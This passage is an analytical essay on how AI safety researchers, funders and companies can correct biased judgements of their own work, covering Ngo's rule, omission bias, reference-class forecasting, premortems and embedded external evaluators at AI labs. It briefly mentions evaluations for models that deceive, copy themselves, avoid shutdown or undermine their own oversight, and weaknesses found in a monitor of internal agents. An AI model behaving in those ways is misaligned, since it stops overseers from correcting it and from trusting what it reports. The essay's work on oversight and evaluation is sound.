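Ngo's rule, in *What just happened?*, is to assume that you are choosing for many other people as well as yourself. His practical reasons include that others may copy a researcher's choice or treat it as permission, and that people with similar beliefs tend to reach similar decisions even if they never speak. He also thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. His moral reason is the Kantian idea that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow.

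The rule makes no difference if benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the number of people, because their ratio stays the same. It matters when a group's effects differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. Suppose 100 safety-minded engineers are considering jobs at a new AI company. Each would do 1 unit of good, but if at least 60 join, the company becomes strong enough to start a race that does 200 units of harm. Once all 100 have joined, any one of them leaving would lose 1 unit of good and prevent none of the harm, even though together they have done 100 units of good and 200 of harm.

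Ngo compares calculations of one person's added effect to the claim that an investor can profit from a stock market bubble by selling just before it bursts. Someone who followed his rule would be less likely to join an organisation they thought unethical in the hope of limiting the damage it does. They would also favour research that rewards deep investigation over research that becomes harmful if too many people do it. Interpretability probably passes this test, since a hundred researchers can try different approaches and check one another's results.

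Choosing for many people doesn't have to mean that everyone does the same thing. In the example, the best outcome is for 59 engineers to join, which does 59 units of good without starting a race. During a debate in September 2026 about an appointment at OpenAI, one participant similarly suggested that some thoughtful people could specialise in joining powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stayed independent. It is hard to decide who should join, because the people who most want the jobs will tend to count themselves among the 59.

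Ngo recommends applying the rule too often rather than too rarely, even if this sacrifices some good, because it makes people more trustworthy. But in the same example, if all 100 stay away, they lose those 59 units. It is unclear how much a reputation for restraint is worth, particularly if few people notice the restraint.

### Why doing nothing may be the larger risk

In a 2021 online discussion, someone asked Christiano to imagine that his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain how. He suggested that he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of something false or made them less worried about alignment. He might also have made irresponsible projects look more respectable or brought dangerous AI closer.

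He still thought that, once people make a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually a much bigger concern than the chance that it does net harm. It takes a lot of effort to change the world much, so he doubted that people often do so by accident. He also worried that tentative arguments about side effects were paralysing people.

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good and will certainly do 0.5 units of harm. Its expected value is 1.5. Raising the chance of success to 30% would add 1 unit, while removing the harm would add only 0.5, so a researcher should spend more time making the project work than worrying about its side effects. If the harm were 3 units instead, the expected value would be −1, and the harm would deserve most of the attention. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the size of the side effects and can't be used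 to show that they are small.

Christiano also guessed that about half of all well-intentioned actions end up making the world worse through consequences that nobody could have predicted. This is compatible with his argument, because if such consequences are equally likely to add or subtract 100 units, a project with a predictable benefit of 2 will do harm half the time and still be worth doing on average. Unpredictable consequences like these don't call for a corrective discount, because they don't lean in one direction.

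One participant objected that a small group with better ideas can still speed up a whole field. Another noted that building AI is itself the kind of project that well-meaning people start, and that it might turn out very badly. Christiano allowed some exceptions to his argument, such as attempts to gain political power or to undermine other people's plans. He also sympathised with extreme caution in biosecurity, where doing harm seems easier than doing good.

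Christiano's argument applies well to interpretability research. Sam Marks of Anthropic says that many interpretability researchers think their field produces shoddy work and illusory progress. If they are right, b may be large while the side effects are small. The argument applies less well to the frontier job, because people often take such jobs to gain influence, which is close to one of Christiano's exceptions.

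Out of caution, some alignment researchers avoid questions that seem to be about capabilities, or keep their answers secret. Marks also thinks both habits make it harder to do good science. He considers practical applications a good way to tell real interpretability findings from illusory ones, but useful applications are also the ones most likely to speed up AI. A researcher who avoids them may do less harm but also find it harder to tell whether the work has any benefit.

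### Omission bias

People may avoid a useful project because harm they cause feels worse than harm they allow. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment, published in 1990, in which participants imagined that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Asked for the highest vaccine risk they would accept, most participants gave a figure well below 9 in 10,000. These reluctant participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk at all.

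A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 leaves the child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000 from the disease. In effect, the average reluctant participant gave deaths from the vaccine twice the weight of deaths from the disease. A safety researcher with the same attitude would behave as if h were 2, without any evidence that they had underestimated the harm.

Regret may be part of why people are reluctant to act. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students about two investors, one who had switched shares and one who had kept theirs. Both had made the same profit and missed the same larger one. Forty-two students thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. Similarly, a researcher might regret publishing a paper that sped up AI more than withholding one that could have exposed a dangerous model. Uncertainty seems to increase this reluctance. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*,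 Ritov and Baron (2012) found more resistance to vaccination when an unidentifiable group of children was at special risk, even though the overall risk was the same.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which pooled 21 samples, found a moderate difference in how people judge acts and omissions. The difference was weaker for decisions than for blame, and there were some signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb dispute whether the vaccination studies show omission bias at all. These findings are weak grounds for assuming that safety researchers are too cautious, especially since nobody in the experiments had a career or salary that depended on choosing to act.

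### Who applies the correction

Advice to discount one's own work may mostly reach people who already do so. Suppose two researchers each estimate a benefit-to-harm ratio of 5. The first is careful, and their estimate is accurate (b × h = 1). The second is careless and overestimates the ratio by a factor of 10 (b × h = 10). An article recommends dividing by 6. The careful researcher follows the advice and drops a project that would have done five times as much good as harm. The careless one ignores it and continues with a project that does twice as much harm as good. The advice has made things worse, even though the correction was roughly right for the average of the two.

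The same problem arises with jobs. If conscientious people refuse to work at frontier companies, the companies may hire people who worry less. This is a good reason to take a frontier job if the post has real authority and the replacement would be much less careful, but not if the next candidate would be another safety researcher making the same argument, which Ngo says has often happened. The problem is smaller for interpretability research at a university, because a researcher who leaves doesn't hand anybody control over a powerful model.

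Careful insiders may also change less than they hope. Marks asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI company to have his results. A yes would suggest that he isn't mainly helping Anthropic beat its rivals. He now publishes less than he used to, and accepts that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is routine or reveals details of Anthropic's training methods. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it.

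Yudkowsky feared that people underestimate the harm their self-interested actions do to others. If they overestimated it instead, he wrote, they would need a rule telling them to act anyway, or they would "refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen". No study seems to have measured whether conscientious AI safety researchers overestimate this harm. If someone turns down a well-paid job out of caution, the refusal alone doesn't show whether they corrected for their bias well or overcorrected.

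### Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of humanity permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to help because a frontier company can do a lot to improve safety on its own.

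A seat on a safety committee involves little or no technical work, so it shouldn't directly speed up AI much. One reader who considers technical jobs at OpenAI unethical thought this role defensible. The role's benefit depends mainly on whether the committee can restrain the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model. But another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, which can do harm before any release.

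Ngo thought the appointment was a mistake, and gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre where he thinks Christiano's ideas are the main influence. He repeated his complaint that ties to OpenAI had compromised safety researchers, himself included, and argued that Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak frankly about AI companies. The discussion also covered whether Christiano had agreed not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and hadn't discussed it in public, and explained why. The reader who had called the role defensible found the explanation reasonable.

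One of the harms Christiano had listed in 2021 was making an irresponsible project look respectable. Neither he nor Ngo can measure this harm. If his work on the committee lowers the three-year risk by a hundredth, the reduction is 0.15 percentage points. If his presence reassures governments enough to delay a useful law, that could easily raise the risk by as much. His record in the role should gradually provide some evidence, especially if the committee ever has to decide whether to stop a release that the company wants.

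### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how large b and h are, whether others would copy a researcher's choice, who would fill a job that a careful person refused, and whether a safety committee has real power. Karnofsky's and Christiano's arguments are mostly about such facts, and so, by his own account, is Yudkowsky's. He defends moral rules because people who break them for good reasons tend to cause bad results, and says that minds with reliable judgement wouldn't need the same rules.

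Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose everyone accepted that the frontier job would do 15 units of good and 12 of harm. Someone who cares only about the total would take it, but someone who thinks causing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it would compare 15 with 24 and refuse. Baron and Ritov call such a preference a bias because it leads to worse outcomes, but a person who believes in a duty not to cause harm has a reason for it that no experiment can refute. People can also reasonably differ over how much expected good to give up for a smaller chance of disaster. Ngo's rule raises a factual question, whether others will copy a choice, and one that is partly about values, whether to follow a principle that others ignore.

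A moral weight of 2 on harm has the same effect on the arithmetic as a correction of h = 2 for bias, so a researcher who doesn't say which they mean may argue about evidence with someone who disagrees about ethics. Geoffrey Irving, who has since joined the British government's AI Security Institute, has written that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thinks the case for doing it anyway is correct in many instances, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Better estimates might remove his unease if it came from a suspicion that the existing ones were too favourable, but not if it came from a moral objection to contributing to the danger.

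## Procedures that do not rely on self-assessment

A researcher who applies a corrective discount has to choose its size, and the same bias can affect that choice. Other procedures base part of the judgement on something the researcher can't easily influence, such as the record of past projects, a promise written before the results came in, or the opinion of people with no stake in the work.

### Forecasting from a reference class

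In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar finished projects, works out how far their results differed from the original forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. The method is meant to correct optimism about one's own impact, and it works even if nobody knows why the earlier forecasts were wrong.

Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl assembled the best-known data in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Forecasts of benefits could be worse. In a later study, the same team found that new railways carried, on average, about half the passengers predicted.

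Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought many promoters had deliberately lowered their estimates to win approval. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute this, and argue that much of the apparent overrun comes from changes to a project after the first estimate. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the date the builder signs the contract. The forecaster therefore has to compare a new estimate with past estimates made at the same stage.

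The British Treasury's Green Book, a manual for judging public spending, requires officials to adjust for optimism. Guidance from 2003 gives a range of adjustments for each type of project. For unusual civil engineering works, officials start by adding 66% to the estimated cost. They can reduce this to as little as 6% as they bring the known causes of overruns under control. An estimate of £100 million therefore starts at £166 million. If the team shows that it has dealt with causes responsible for 40% of the usual overrun, the addition falls to 39.6% and the total to about £140 million. If it claims to have dealt with nearly all of them, the total could fall to £106 million. Unless somebody else checks the team's claims, up to £60 million can depend on its opinion of its own management.

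Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI later produced transport figures that let officials choose how much risk of an overrun to accept. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used them to check the budget for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, they would have needed to add 40% (£357 million in total) for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% (£400 million) for an 80% chance. Edinburgh eventually built a line from parts of two planned routes, three years late and for a reported £776 million. This outcome gives no sign that Arup's figures were too cautious, though it doesn't test them directly because the project was different.

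Evidence that the method improves forecasts is encouraging but limited. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on real projects, mostly in construction, and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the usual methods. In a forecasting tournament about world events, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that volunteers randomly assigned to a short training course were 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones. The course also taught other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to reference classes alone. The effect of the Green Book is less clear. Ten years after the guidance appeared, Britain's National Audit Office described over-optimism as a persistent problem in government projects. Even a drop in overruns wouldn't show that forecasts had improved, because a bigger budget is harder to exceed.

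### Why AI safety has no good reference class

Nobody has a figure for how much an alignment project lowered the risk of catastrophe, as they do for a railway's final cost and passenger numbers, so past projects can't supply an average to start a forecast from. The choice of reference class is also open to argument, which lets a researcher choose the more flattering comparison. Someone forecasting the value of a new organisation that tests AI models could compare it with car crash testing, which most people consider a success, or with the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008.

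The method works better for smaller questions with observable answers, such as whether a team will finish on time, whether another group will reproduce its result, or whether anyone will still be using its tool two years later. Suppose a funder finds that 10 of 40 past monitoring projects produced a tool that outsiders were still using after two years. A new applicant estimates their chance of doing the same at 80%. The funder should start from 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the applicant already has a company waiting to use the tool, and successful projects had such a partner three times as often as unsuccessful ones, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%.

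In 2022 Open Philanthropy reported on 743 predictions its staff had made about grants. The staff's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but their average squared error was 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Most of the predictions concerned events within a few years, so they show how well the staff could forecast a grantee's progress but provide little evidence about whether the grants reduced risk.

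### Commitments made in advance

Before they know how a project will turn out, people can also write down what result would change their minds and by what date, what they will do in response, and who will decide whether that result has occurred. Committing in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result or let a standard drift.

Researchers who write down their expectations before a test make any later change of mind visible. Suppose a researcher agrees to stop work on a monitoring method if an outside team finds that it misses more than half of the sabotage attempts planted in a test. Before the test, the researcher records a 50% chance that the method is useful, and estimates that a useful method would pass 90% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time. If the method fails, the chance that it is useful falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. A disappointed researcher might then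 decide that the test was unfair and that even a good method would often fail it, which would contradict the recorded estimate of 90%.

The best evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers publicly register their plans before a study. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over this period, and existing treatments may have become harder to improve on. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that a journal had accepted before the results existed. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't explain the whole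 gap.

Finding a result that would change someone's mind about AI is hard. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet the participants expected answers to even the best short-term questions to resolve only a small part of their disagreement, because much of it concerned what would happen over many decades.

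A commitment is also weaker if the person who made it judges whether it applies. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that mattered for its early warning of runaway progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

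METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. When it is this unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, the outcome depends mostly on which answer is the default. A company could settle this beforehand by agreeing to treat a threshold as crossed once an outside evaluator sees, say, a 30% chance that it has been.

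### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out their reasons until the list is complete, and then they revise the plan. They write alone first because junior staff may otherwise wait to hear what their manager thinks.

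Imagining that a project has already caused harm could help a team identify harms that nobody has listed, which a corrective discount can't do. An interpretability team could imagine that it is 2030 and that its paper made the world more dangerous. One member might write that companies used the method to train stronger models, and another that the method was flawed and led a company to believe an unsafe model was safe. The team could then decide to leave some details out of the paper, or to test the method on models with known hidden flaws before publishing.

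Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies run a premortem before deploying a model, in which staff write out a plausible chain of decisions that ends in disaster. The chain is the part that helps with normalisation of deviance, because staff who have to write "we made a third exception because the first two went well" may recognise a step they have already taken.

The experimental support for premortems is thin. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes, but the study measured how many reasons people gave, not how many were right. Treating the event as certain also affected that number more than imagining it in the past. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic.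 A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. Klein was also testing his own technique. Still, a premortem takes less than an hour, so even a small benefit would make it worth doing.

### Accident boards and confidential reports

Aviation separates the people who investigate accidents from those who build, fly and regulate aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collects the wreckage and records, determines the probable cause, publishes its findings and recommends changes. It has the legal power to demand evidence, and Congress funds it. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers because they know their own aircraft best, but they don't take part in its final analysis.

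The US National Transportation Safety Board can't enforce its recommendations, but by its own count regulators and companies act on more than 80% of them. Air travel has become far safer since Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s. Better engines, navigation and training also helped, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the board.

Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI, partly because full publication would let outsiders see what a company's staff knew and when. An accident board mainly addresses normalisation of deviance, since it reconstructs how people came to treat a warning sign as acceptable. But it starts work only after an accident, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to investigate it. The board could still investigate smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI chose which days outsiders would examine.

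Confidential reporting can give earlier warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Its staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. These are useful for discovering dangers but not for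 estimating how common they are, since nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

A reporting system for AI could have passed on what one OpenAI team saw in May 2026 to the people responding in July, and to other companies running similar tests. But AI researchers who report problems risk losing their jobs or the value of their shares, and these aren't penalties a regulator can waive. Some reports would also describe weaknesses that attackers could use. A workable system would need legal protection for people who report, and a trusted body that could warn every company without publishing the details.

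### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI used to work mostly from what a company sent them, often shortly before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, has a stake in this argument because it offers the kind of deeper-access evaluation it recommends, but the timing of the breach supports it.

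Outside reviewers have found mistakes. When METR examined Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and accepted it only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools similar to its own risk assessment staff's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests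 capture behaviour such as deception.

Companies decide how much access outside assessors get, and they can narrow it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, during METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, which bears closely on whether a company's safety work keeps pace. At OpenAI, Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

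Anthropic used to have the right to veto an entire METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had this right over the review but removed nothing. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only require redactions in categories set beforehand. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

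Evaluators can partly make up for missing evidence by describing what is missing. METR may disclose whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and Apollo may explain publicly what it was unable to examine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She helped with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, and says a careful reader of it can interpret the events about as well as she can. This aim conflicts with withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is what Anthropic said its redactions to METR's October assessment did. That is a legitimate concern for anyone who fears capabilities acceleration, though withholding such information also suits a company with rivals.

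METR took no money from Anthropic for that assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal on public support for evaluators by 15 December.

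An experiment in India suggests that auditors' independence matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly gave some factories a different system. An official assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who paid. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

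Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and partly because some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with them. One member of METR's October team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. That is about as much as the field can do, because very few people understand the newest models and don't know anyone who builds them.

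None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can publish a warning, but the company decides whether to act on it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies need to be obliged to fix what evaluators find, or the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The NTSB cannot ground aircraft either, but the FAA, which reads the NTSB's reports, can.

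Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will choose the auditors themselves. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors will start work before part of what they should check has been settled.

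It is too early to say whether embedded evaluation makes AI companies safer, but it has produced findings that the companies might not have published themselves. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

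### How procedures lose their force

Most procedures work best when they are new and the people using them believe in them. In 2009, a study of eight hospitals around the world found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using a short safety checklist. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths at 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist and found no significant change (0.71% before and 0.65% after), although nearly all the hospitals reported using it. Surgery in Ontario was already safer, so there was less room for improvement, but staff can also tick a box without having the conversation it is meant to record.

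The procedures in this section can also drift. Planners who know that the Treasury will add 66% can lower their first estimate to offset this. Team members can bring the same three worries to every premortem. A company can grant exceptions to a written commitment until exceptions are routine. Barkett and colleagues argue that drift happens through following rules rather than breaking them, so new rules alone are unlikely to stop it.

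Reports can also accumulate without anyone acting on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

Because embedded evaluators share an office with the people they assess, they come to like them, adopt their view of what is normal, and may hope to be invited back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Fixed terms and rotating staff would reduce these risks, but evaluators would leave just as they came to understand the company.

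The most direct check is to plant problems and see whether the procedure finds them. In 2015 undercover government testers got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a weakness that years of routine screening had not revealed. An AI company could hide five known flaws in the material it gives its reviewers. Reviewers who catch 70% of flaws would miss all five about 0.2% of the time, while reviewers who catch 10% would miss all five 59% of the time. Someone outside the review team would have to plant the flaws, and the company would have to publish how many the reviewers found.

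### What a researcher, a funder and a company can use

A researcher working alone can't hire an auditor and has too few past projects to form a reference class, so advance commitments suit them best. Before starting, they can write a page with a forecast, a date and a result that would make them stop. They can give it to a colleague who doubts the project and has permission to ask about it later. The colleague matters more than the page, because a researcher can forget a promise that nobody else has seen. A premortem with two or three friends takes an hour.

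Funders see many projects, so they can build the record of forecasts and results that AI safety lacks. They could require every applicant to forecast a few observable results, and pay someone else to check them. If they can't afford to check every grant, they should choose which to check at random, because grantees and staff will otherwise put forward the successes. A funder with 200 grants could check 40 and estimate the success rate to within about 14 percentage points. Publishing the staff's forecasts as well as the grantees' would help check the funder's own optimism.

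Companies need independent review most, because they can do great harm and their written standards can drift. Confidential reporting would help information reach the people who need it, and evaluators with a protected budget could judge whether the company had crossed its own thresholds. For the review to have force, at least one of the people who receive reports or evaluate the company must be able to delay a release, or have the backing of a regulator who can. A company can grant this authority itself, but it can also withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when a delay would be expensive.
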